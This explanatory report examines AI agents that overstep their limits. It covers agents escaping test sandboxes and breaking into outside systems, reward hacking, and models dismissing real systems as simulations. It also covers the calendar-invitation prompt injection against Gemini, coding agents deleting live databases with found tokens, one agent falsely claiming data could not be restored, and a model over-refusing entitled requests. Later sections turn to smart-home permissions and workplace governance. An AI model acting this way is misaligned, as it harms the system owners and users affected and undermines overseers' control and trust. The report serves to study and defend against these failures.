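In the most severe incident OpenAI has identified, its agents escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company then began searching its records for other incidents. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notice does not necessarily mean an agent broke in, because OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether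 the information an agent reached was meant to be public. The review covers about 50 petabytes of records, costs more than $500,000 a day and was still under way in October, so the number of notices will probably rise. OpenAI acknowledges in CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* that in some cases its models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied".

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident was found among them in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

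The two companies' figures are not comparable because OpenAI counted organisations it had notified, including doubtful cases, while Anthropic counted severe incidents. Four in 481 million is also not a useful failure rate, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little chance to reach anyone else's system. The scan also does not rule out lesser incidents, such as the false police tip in Philadelphia.

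### Re-running the incidents with altered evidence

To find out what had caused the models' behaviour, Anthropic cut each transcript off at a chosen moment, changed some of the remaining text and had the model continue from there many times. Another model then judged whether each continuation included the harmful action. This gives better evidence of causes than asking a model to explain itself, because it tests whether changing one thing changes the behaviour.

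For Opus 4.7, they added either a sign that the company was real or a sign that the attack was unauthorized:

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Made changes, scanned the system or tried to bypass a login | Left the company alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 31.3% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| A notice in the company's system that it did not permit access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 77.1% |
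| A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The two statements about permission made a large difference, while the registration record made little, presumably because Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real. So the model seems to have attacked because it assumed it had permission, and a sentence could correct that assumption. A notice on a website may therefore restrain some agents even when nothing enforces it, though an instruction from the principal works better.

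Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Shortly before the model committed to publishing the package, the researchers added signs that the registry was real. The model then acknowledged that the registry might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, much as before. It stopped publishing by the original route only when told directly that the server was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of runs.

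The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems and accounts named in its task were in scope. Without a reminder, it never stopped. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% after three turns. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

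This result means that a limit stated in the mandate at the start of a task may have lost much of its influence by the hundredth action. The program that runs the agent's tools could repeat the limit after every result, but Anthropic tested only single reminders, so it is unclear how well constant repetition would work.

The internal research model's decision to stop was partly luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the moment it had recognised the real company, for up to ten actions each time, the model backed off in only 5.5% of runs. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would take about 130 actions for the model to become more likely than not to stop. If its decisions depended heavily on earlier ones, as the momentum effect suggests, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

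Most of the re-runs began after the model had already misbehaved, which may have made further misconduct more likely. Anthropic also used a model to imitate the results of some tool calls, and it could not check every judgement of the models that graded the runs. It therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages.

### New tests on simulated systems

Anthropic also built tests in which each model did a task from the beginning on simulated systems. One was a capture-the-flag exercise with no solution within its stated scope. The researchers counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Another test gave the models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their sandbox.

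| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in both tests, but somewhat worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the capture-the-flag exercise. The fall from 82% to about 30% therefore shows that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, but does not establish that models improved steadily. The sandbox test shows a clearer downward trend.

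The rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because another model ran each scenario and tried to provoke misconduct. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model appeared to believe that the situation was fake in some way. That belief was correct, so the test can't show that the model would have done the same to a system it thought was real. But Mythos 5 wrongly held the same belief when it was acting on the real internet.

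Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its sandbox test gives some reason for doubt, because most models often tried to cross a boundary during ordinary technical work. The OpenAI agents that entered the Medicare service and spent the test tokens weren't assigned to hack anything either. But they were internal models, and the one in the Medicare case lacked the usual safeguards of a public product.

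### Open connections and no way to give up

Misconfigured test environments are the simplest explanation for Anthropic's four incidents. In July the company thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's own behavior. It still believes that none would have happened if the evaluator had isolated the exercises from the internet as intended. Developers can prevent such accidents by testing every connection before a run and watching for unexpected traffic.

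But an open connection explains only how the models could reach outside systems, not why they attacked those systems or why one statement about permission stopped Opus 4.7 completely. OpenAI also could not have simply isolated the Medicare agent, because its research needed the web.

Some of the models also lacked a workable way to abandon a task. To test a remedy, Anthropic re-ran the internal research model with instructions that let it end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking a fault had made success impossible. When the re-runs started as the model discovered its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When they started later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. This option therefore seems to work best if the agent knows about it before it starts looking for alternatives.

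### Training that rewards workarounds

Models often learn to cheat in training, as Gray Swan pointed out, and this may have contributed to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach. It reports that complex cheating became more common during the run and that training then reinforced it.

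Agents are more likely to overstep when they can't solve a task honestly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the breach. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

Anthropic has more direct evidence that learning to cheat can lead a model to overstep. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more likely to cheat, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face scenario. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary Claude models Anthropic tested never did. But the variant was an extreme case, and Anthropic has not confirmed that cheating caused its own incidents.

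If this explanation is right, developers need to find and repair training tasks that reward workarounds. Anthropic has fixed or removed many such tasks and believes its newer models have benefited, although it changed other parts of their training too. In August OpenAI described two plans but gave no results. It said it was making more use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and was building training tasks that teach a model to keep to its permissions when it finds a way to exceed them, such as an exposed credential.

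### Biased reading of the evidence

The models also misread evidence that they could interpret correctly in other circumstances. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31% during the period when it was deliberating about whether the systems were real.

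One possible reason is that models spend much of their training in simulations, where a model that assumes "simulation" whenever it is unsure will usually be right. Anthropic found a few training episodes in which Mythos 5 used this assumption to justify reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying for a ticket with a colleague's card. These episodes made up about 0.025% of the total and occurred mostly in computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. But milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding them.

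It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output indicated that they were real. Such tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic regards this as weak evidence.

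Nor does the explanation fit every case. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, so its error concerned permission.

The finding supports preventing overstepping with rules that don't depend on what the agent believes about its surroundings. For example, a model that follows OpenAI's rule to treat side effects as real doesn't need to decide whether a website is a simulation. The finding also supports automatic checks that are given an agent's actions but not its explanations, since the fresh copies judged better without the history.

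### Teaching a model to stop

Anthropic has tested one way to reduce biased reasoning through training. It takes an ordinary training task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible, such as a block the model ought to respect, and rewards the model only for accepting failure. Researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of these tasks. They compared it with the midway version and the released Mythos 5 in 12 simulated scenarios, with another model scoring biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The midway version averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the version with the extra tasks 2.8.

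Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early versions of a few such tasks and another without them. It worried that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake and doubts that they caused much of the laziness. The tasks may not account for the whole difference between the two versions, because the released one also had a penalty for asking unnecessary questions.

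OpenAI tested a remedy that required no new training. It measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, then added the instructions and surrounding software used in the public version of ChatGPT. The tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The result suggests that someone who connects a model to their own agent software may lose protection that the developer's product provides.

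## Agents in the home

People who connect a model to their own agent software at home have no IT department to check the result. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested agents on Home Assistant, an open-source program that controls lights, heating and other connected devices. They observe that such software takes so much technical skill to set up and maintain that some people abandon it. An agent could help by reading error logs and repairing failed routines, but it would then administer the system as well as use it, and perhaps nobody in the home could check its work.

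A household also has several residents but often only one account holder. *Enabling Multi-User Controls in Smart Home Devices* (2017) describes how one family member commonly buys a device and links it to their own account, and the whole home then shares it. Most devices at the time gave each person either complete access or none. Yet *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) points out that these systems affect the physical surroundings of everyone who lives there. Unlike an employee who dislikes the cameras at work, a teenager or grandparent who dislikes the ones at home usually has nowhere else to go.

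If the lock, the camera, the heating and the shopping account each have their own app, a mistake in one seldom affects the others. An agent with access to all four could respond to a misheard sentence by unlocking a door or spending money.

### Who may instruct the agent about what

In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) asked 425 people in the United States who should be able to do what in a home with connected devices. Each participant considered one of 22 actions, such as turning on the lights or watching live video, and decided whether a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should be allowed to do it always, sometimes or never.

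Averaged over the 22 actions, 93.5% of participants would always give a spouse access, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter, 8.3% for the 8-year-old and 0.7% for a neighbour. Answers also varied by action, even on a single device. Averaged over all six people, about a third of participants would never let the person play music through a voice assistant, but nearly 60% would never let them order things with it. Only 5.3% would always let the 16-year-old place orders, though another 73.7% would sometimes allow it. Households therefore need to set permissions for each action, because access to the whole speaker covers both music and shopping.

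He et al. suggest default rules based on participants' answers. Anyone at home may adjust the lights, only a spouse may place orders or add new users without conditions, young children need supervision, and nobody may delete the logs. Visitors may not control locks, doors or cameras, but this rule would need exceptions because two-thirds of participants would sometimes let a babysitter answer the doorbell.

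The participants judged imagined situations, and some had never used such devices. They also decided only what other people could do, whereas a babysitter might have views on what the parents may monitor. Whoever pays for the heating can reasonably decide who adjusts it, but adults should decide whether to share their own location and conversations, even if someone else owns the device that recorded them.

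### Four people and five devices

Suppose Nadia lives with her partner Sam, their 8-year-old son Leo, and her mother Ruth, who has arthritis and walks with difficulty. One agent controls five devices. In the table, "see" means reading a device's state or recordings, "operate" means changing what it does, and "approve" means agreeing to someone else's request.

| Device | Nadia and Sam | Ruth | Leo | Limit the agent cannot change |
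|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-door lock | See, operate, approve Leo's requests | See, operate, approve Leo's requests | Must ask an adult | Always opens by hand from the inside |
| Porch camera | See; both must approve new settings | See | See who is at the door | Faces the street, and a light shows when it is on |
| Thermostat | See, operate | See, operate | See; operate between 18 and 21°C | Keeps its setting between 16 and 25°C |
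| Water heater | See, operate | See, operate | No access | Refuses settings below 60°C; a valve cools the water before it reaches the taps |
| Speaker that can order shopping | Operate, approve Leo's orders | Operate, approve Leo's orders | Play music; must ask an adult to order | The bank refuses more than $100 of orders a week |

Nadia bought the devices, but she and Sam have equal permissions. The survey by He and colleagues did not cover an older parent who lives in the house, as Ruth does. If the family treated her as a visiting relative, the suggested defaults would keep her from using the lock on her own front door.

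Nobody can delete individual entries from the agent's log, but the system erases every entry after 30 days because a permanent record of the front door would also show when everyone came home.

The limits in the right-hand column still apply if the agent misunderstands a request or somebody takes over Nadia's account. The water heater needs both a maximum and a minimum temperature, because water at 60°C can scald within seconds and harmful bacteria can grow in a much cooler tank. An agent trying to save electricity might turn the tank down far enough for bacteria to grow, and nobody in the family would notice.

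The permissions work only if the agent correctly identifies who is speaking. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed around one person that came to involve others. Some assistants could mistake a person with a similar voice for their main user and give that person access to the user's information. If the family's agent mistook Leo for Nadia once in 100 requests, and he made ten requests a day, he would get an adult's permissions about once every ten days.

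That hardly matters for music, but the agent should ask for confirmation on an adult's phone before it places an order or unlocks a door. He et al. also mention that a burglar might call through a window and ask a voice assistant to open the door. For Ruth, a button beside her chair would be safer than a voice command and nearly as easy to use. When the agent can't tell who is speaking, it should apply Leo's permissions.

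### When residents want different things

*Sam asks where Nadia is.* The agent might be able to work this out from her calendar, her phone or the time she left the house. Sam may only want to know when to start dinner, but the agent can't tell whether he is checking up on her. It should answer only if Nadia has chosen to share her location with him. Otherwise, it should offer to send her a message. It should make the same offer when it doesn't know where she is, so that Sam can't learn anything from a refusal.

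*Leo asks the agent to open the door.* He has come home early from school, and Nadia and Sam are not answering their phones. Ruth can approve the request, but if Nadia were the only approver, Leo would have to wait outside. From inside, he can open the door by hand without asking. That carries some risk, but a lock that could trap him in a fire would be worse.

Gemini for Home, Google's household assistant, can now answer questions about named people. Android Authority's *Google Home is getting faster, better with context* describes a May 2026 update that lets a user save the nanny's name as Alice and later ask when the nanny came home. The assistant may then search the camera history for a face tagged as Alice. Parents have an obvious reason to ask, but one member of a household could presumably use the same function to check when another came home. The family should tell a nanny about the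 cameras before she accepts the job, and should not tag her face unless she agrees. Guests should be able to stay in a room without a camera or an active microphone.

*Ruth wants the house at 23°C and Sam wants 19°C.* If the agent followed the latest request, they could spend the evening overruling each other. *MAP* (2025), a study of agents that serve several people, includes a scenario in which roommates have agreed on a normal temperature of 70°F (21°C). In another scenario, a care robot serves residents with conflicting needs in alphabetical order. The order is arbitrary, but residents can't get served sooner by insisting. Ruth and Sam could agree on 21°C and put a heater in her room.

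Leaving such decisions to the model is risky. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in simulated workplaces where several people shared an agent. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 out of 100 for protecting restricted information in the first round of a conversation, but 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 overall for protecting information, but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to an answer. An agent that behaved this way would often refuse Ruth's legitimate requests. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, scoring 98.1 for protection and 92.9 for helpfulness.

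The workplace tests also gave each person a level of authority, but Nadia and Sam have no such ranking. Yang and colleagues say that real systems should base authority on ownership, delegation and consent, and let people contest the agent's decisions.

### The calendar-invitation study

An outsider may also try to give the agent instructions. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used prompt injection to operate devices in a home through Google's Gemini assistant. They sent the user a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions for Gemini. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title with the rest of the calendar. When the user then thanked it, Gemini opened the windows. In other tests it turned on the boiler or the lights. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

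Google had already tried to separate these functions. The part of Gemini that read the calendar could not directly start the part that controlled the home. But it passed its output to a central model that could start either, so the instruction still reached the home controls.

The researchers analysed 14 kinds of attack, including ones that stole emails or streamed video of the user. They rated each attack's risk by combining its likelihood with its worst effect on the user's safety, privacy, finances or daily life. Ten were rated high or worse. Turning on the boiler or lights was rated high, and opening the windows was rated critical because it could let in a burglar or let someone photograph the user at home. The attacker needed only an ordinary computer, the user's email address and less than a day to prepare.

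These ratings are the researchers' judgements and do not measure how often such attacks happen. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes the attacks as "exceedingly rare". Some calendars accept invitations only from known senders, which would stop many strangers but not a spouse, a boss or a former friend. Nassi and colleagues say a spouse might use such an attack to find out where the user is.

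Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google then required the user's approval for more of the risky actions, including device control, and improved its detection of malicious instructions and suspicious links. It reran the original attacks and many variations, and reports that its defences held. Nassi and colleagues estimate that, with the defences they recommend, the remaining risk would range from very low to medium, depending on the attack. The risk from the attack that opens the windows would fall from critical to medium. These estimates don't measure how well Google's changes work. Google has since written that prompt injection is not a problem it can solve and move on from.

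The family's permissions would not stop such an attack. If Sam asks about his calendar and the agent reads a hidden instruction to unlock the front door, it already has Sam's permission to do so. A confirmation request on his phone would help if he noticed that he had asked only about his calendar. A stricter control would block all device commands for the rest of a session once the agent had read text from outside the home. But then Sam couldn't ask it to check when his last meeting ends and warm the house in time.

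Limits built into devices help against only some attacks. A thermostat can block dangerous temperatures, but a lock has no safe middle setting, so confirmation matters most for locks.

### What current products offer

Google Home can recognise residents and lets users invite other people, but these controls fall well short of the permissions in the table. Android Central's *Workspace users are welcomed Home, as Google adds smart home support* reports that users can invite others to a home in the Google Home app so that they can control its devices. Gemini for Home can tell residents apart by voice and face, including children, according to Infobae's *Gemini aprende a conocer a tu familia* (2026). Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that users can now set a camera event to start a household routine, but not from a child account managed through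 Family Link. None of these reports describes a way to let one resident play music but not unlock the door.

Apple's HomeKit already offered somewhat finer control in 2018. A study by He and colleagues that year found that an owner could let another user view devices without controlling them, or control them only from inside the home.

Home Assistant's built-in interface for language models lets them access only the devices that the user has exposed and excludes administrative tasks. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez found this too narrow and gave their agents a broader interface. That was reasonable in a controlled test with some simulated devices, but a household with a real lock would be safer with the narrow one. Their test tasks came from the hardest category of HomeBench, a set of 175,000 cases. This category mixes valid and invalid commands for several devices. The best model in the original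 HomeBench results succeeded on 38% of those tasks, though newer models may do better.

The same gap exists outside the home. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, concludes that commercial agents tend to offer letting an AI judge the action as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Users can't always control that judgement. In this family's case, the agent would either have to ask Nadia for permission every time it used a lamp or let a model make decisions about the front door.

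### Independence and surveillance

An agent can give older and disabled people more independence. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) summarizes research in which voice control helps people with limited movement or poor memory to operate devices and remember their medicines. Sensors can detect a fall and alert a carer, and automatic changes to light and noise can protect an autistic person from sensory overload. The paper's evidence for its own household agent is weaker. It comes from a workshop with 12 people and from comparisons with other systems, and the paper gives two different sets of figures for those comparisons.

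The main benefit for Ruth may be letting a friend in without a painful walk to the door. If Nadia had to approve every unlocking, Ruth would be better protected from fraudsters, but she would need her daughter's permission to have a visitor.

The sensors that could detect Ruth's fall could also show how often she gets up at night. An alert after a fall gives Nadia most of the safety benefit, while a daily report on her mother's movements adds little and takes away much of Ruth's privacy. Ruth should decide who receives the alerts and the reports. If dementia left her unable to decide, the family could begin with only the fall alert.

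People can also use shared histories to control each other. Chen and colleagues describe parents who read their children's conversations with an assistant, and people who used a shared account to check whether others were following its rules. Users responded by deleting their history, leaving out sensitive details or moving to a private account. Others later used some people's private questions about a disagreement to confront them. Only 6 of the 118 cases of risk in the review concerned households and families, so there is little evidence on how common this is at home.

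A controlling partner could use an agent to do more than read messages. He et al. list abusive partners among the threats in a connected home, but the study's participants who trusted spouses so widely were probably imagining a good relationship. If Nadia were the only administrator, she could lock Sam out or turn down the heating from another city. Making Sam an administrator too would protect him, but it would give him the same power over her. Neither should be able to track the other's phone or add an indoor camera without the other's agreement, and each should be able to remove their own phone, voice and face from the system without asking. Ordinary keys, light switches and a dial on the thermostat would also let anyone in the household live there without using the agent.

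## Agents in the workplace

A company can assign more people to control an agent than a household can, but it may also have hundreds of agents and lose track of some of them. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, warns that some employee has already connected an agent without telling anyone. It argues that refusing employees' requests to use agents makes matters worse, because staff then use them in secret, where the company can't monitor them and generally can't switch them off.

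### From registration to removal

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends that one central system issue and track every agent's identity and permissions. Suppose that an online furniture shop with 80 employees uses an agent to handle complaints about damaged goods. Its entry in the register might look like this:

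| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Priya, head of customer service, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | Propose refunds for damaged or missing goods |
| May do alone | Read the complaint and the order; ask the customer for a photo |
| Must ask first | Promise a customer a refund |
| May not do | Release a payment; change bank details; open staff records |
| Model and tools | The model's version; the order system; the complaints mailbox |
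| End date | 31 March, unless Priya renews it |
| How to stop it | The IT desk can disable its identity at any hour |

Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) calls the purpose, the systems and the three kinds of action together an "authorized action profile". The law firm suggests putting this profile in the contract with the agent's provider so that both sides can later check the logs against it.

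IMDA would let a company tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A named person is the best choice, because each member of a department can assume that somebody else is watching, and a supervising agent can't be held responsible. That person, the agent's owner, should know the work well enough to recognise a mistake such as a bad refund, and should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. The owner can share the work of oversight with others. In one of IMDA's case studies, an agent drafts reports at PwC Singapore. Its owner confirms that the use is appropriate and that people oversee it, while a technical team watches for changes to the model.

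Registration has to be quick, or employees will avoid it. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of independence. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light process, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the highest need a technical review as well.

The register also needs enforcement. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in the register, and regularly comparing the register with the agents running. That comparison can miss agents on employees' own computers. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* summarises a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that an agent using an employee's local account can impersonate that employee and is hard to track centrally.

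Once registered, an agent should get its permissions by task. Dayos, a company that sells automation software, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly checks a sample of them. For another 30%, the agent finds the cause and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

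The owner should review the agent on a fixed date and whenever something important changes. IMDA's triggers for a review include a new model, a modified tool, a different business use and worse performance. A small change to the agent's instructions may need only a light check, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full review. If the shop started using the refund agent for suppliers' credit notes, the agent would read email from new senders and handle larger sums, even though its software had not changed.

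Companies usually have a routine for withdrawing a departing employee's access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that nobody does the same for agents, so they keep their access after they are no longer needed. It says that non-human identities, which include ordinary programs as well as agents, outnumber human ones by more than 50 to 1 in many companies. At that ratio, the shop would have over 4,000 of them, and reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 330 hours every quarter. Setting an end date for access avoids much of this work, because the access lapses unless the owner renews it.

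To remove the refund agent, the shop should cancel its credentials, stop its scheduled jobs and any agents it started, delete the customer data it copied, and keep its logs. Someone also has to take over the open complaints. IMDA warns that employees may forget how to do essential work by hand, so the shop should occasionally switch the agent off for a day while some employees still remember how to do its work.

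### Separation of duties

Under *separation of duties*, whoever proposes a payment or a code change does not also approve it, so a mistake has to get past two people and a thief needs an accomplice. In a shop, for example, the agent proposes a refund and someone in accounts releases it.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 proposed refunds are wrong and that an independent reviewer misses one in ten of those. Two wrong refunds go through. If the agent approves its own proposals, it may repeat the misreading that caused each mistake, and all 20 could go through. A second copy of the same model would be a better reviewer than the agent itself, but less independent than it appears. If it repeated half the mistakes and missed a tenth of the others, 11 wrong refunds would go through.

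A company can let one agent both propose and approve refunds without noticing. Suppose Tom, in customer service, asks the agent to prepare the day's refunds, and Ines, in accounts, asks the same agent to clear her queue of 60 refunds awaiting approval. The payment system records two people, but one agent has proposed and approved every refund, so an instruction hidden in a complaint could get a false refund paid. Checking the agent's permissions one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because Tom is allowed to propose refunds and Ines is allowed to approve them. The payment system has to check who prepared each refund, and it should refuse approval from that agent, any agent it started, and the person it was working for.

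That last condition is easy to overlook with code. Many companies require a second programmer to approve every change. If an agent has its own identity, a programmer could ask it to write a change and then approve the result as though a colleague had written it. The records would show an author and a reviewer, but only one would be a person.

An agent may also be able to skip the review. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, explains that GitHub, where many companies keep their code, accepts a change from anyone with a valid token unless the company has turned on a protection rule for the main version. By default, that rule doesn't apply to administrators, so an agent using an administrator's token could change the code without anyone's approval.

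The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends splitting work among agents with different roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". At the shop, the reader would open complaints and pass on only an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. The actuator would submit the refund for approval without seeing the customer's text, so a hidden instruction couldn't reach it directly. The guidance also forbids agents from changing their own privileges, because an agent that could do so could take on the second role as well.

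Under the guidance, several agents could approve an action with moderate stakes, but a high-stakes action would also need a person's approval. Approval by several agents is worth much less if they all run on the same model and read the same complaint. Dayos's arrangement raises a similar doubt because its agent settles some access requests with the employee who made them. This is safe only if someone else has already decided what access each employee may have.

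### Failures inside companies

In three failures that became public in 2025 and 2026, an agent was able to destroy something its task did not require it to touch.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies, wrote on X that an AI agent had deleted his live database. He was building an application with the agent, made by the coding platform Replit, and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent could write to live data, and Lemkin's instruction was the only safeguard. The agent told him that nobody could restore the records, but he recovered them with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

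In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the data at Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletion, and Railway's server did not require confirmation. The newest backup PocketOS had elsewhere was three months old. Railway later recovered the data.

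The third failure involved a missing second approval. According to the Financial Times, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes in December 2025, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. This caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that shows customers their spending. Employees told the newspaper that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although they normally would. Amazon publicly blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the interruption affected one service in one region of mainland China. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake. But if an approval rule covers people and not their agents, changes that people delegate can go through without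 a second approval.

### Dividing responsibility between providers and customers

Four companies each controlled part of what happened to PocketOS. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the agent software, Railway ran the server, and PocketOS created the token. Several organisations have published ways to divide responsibility in such cases.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as having four layers: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment where it runs. A well-trained model can still fail because of a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. Anthropic therefore asks customers to choose tools, data, permissions and environments carefully, but doesn't say who is responsible for each layer.

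The Cloud Security Alliance does. Its model has five roles and ten layers, and it makes the agent owner accountable for everything the agent does, a duty that the owner cannot delegate. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, wants model producers, agent developers, the businesses that put agents into service and the people they act for to agree on a division before anyone selects a model. TecnoAndroid compares these three with the positions of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services:

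| Publisher | How it divides the work | Who answers for what the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | By type of cloud service | The customer, for every type |
| Amazon Web Services | No separate scheme for agents | Whoever assembles the system |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Five roles across ten layers | The agent owner |
| CoSAI | By component | One party per component, but the provider and developer together at the highest levels of autonomy |
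| Anthropic | Four layers | Not formally assigned |

Microsoft, Amazon and the Cloud Security Alliance broadly agree that a safer model isn't enough and that somebody has to limit the agent's access. They disagree about who is responsible for what the agent does. Suppose a software company sells a shop a finished refund agent, and a hidden instruction makes the agent send customers' addresses to a stranger. Under Microsoft's division of responsibility, the shop would be responsible. Under Amazon's, the software company would be responsible because it assembled the system, unless the shop had connected the tools itself. The Cloud Security Alliance would hold the agent's owner accountable, whatever the others had done.

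The argument for making customers mostly responsible is that only they have the context to judge an agent's actions. A model's developer can't tell whether an agent that deletes files is causing damage or tidying up. But customers often can't see enough either. In TecnoAndroid's example, a coding agent reads a malicious support ticket and then changes code on GitHub with a developer's token. The instruction is visible in the agent software, but only a token is visible at the service that supplied the ticket, and on GitHub the change looks like the developer's own work. The site reports that 60% of the Claude Code and Claude Desktop agents in monitored organisations contacted at least two outside providers in a single month.

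It seems fair for customers to be responsible for the permissions they grant, and for providers to be responsible for faults that customers can't see or correct. Customers need information to meet their responsibility. IMDA advises companies to ask providers for logs of tool calls, a separate identity for each agent, and details of how they handle data. A company that can't get these should limit what the agent does, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data. Contracts can also settle who pays for a failure.

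### Guidance from public agencies

The main official guidance is not legally binding, and the agencies disagree about how much to delegate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should first consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead. They want people, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. For example, an agent that asks to delete logs should have to wait until a person has reviewed the request.

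IMDA accepts riskier uses if a company limits them. The stricter guidance would presumably rule out one of IMDA's case studies, a payroll agent at the data-privacy company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. The agent receives reference numbers instead of names, salaries and bank details, which stay in protected hardware that also blocks any action outside the limits. The agent can therefore do a sensitive job without seeing the sensitive data, which a simple ban on sensitive tasks doesn't allow for.

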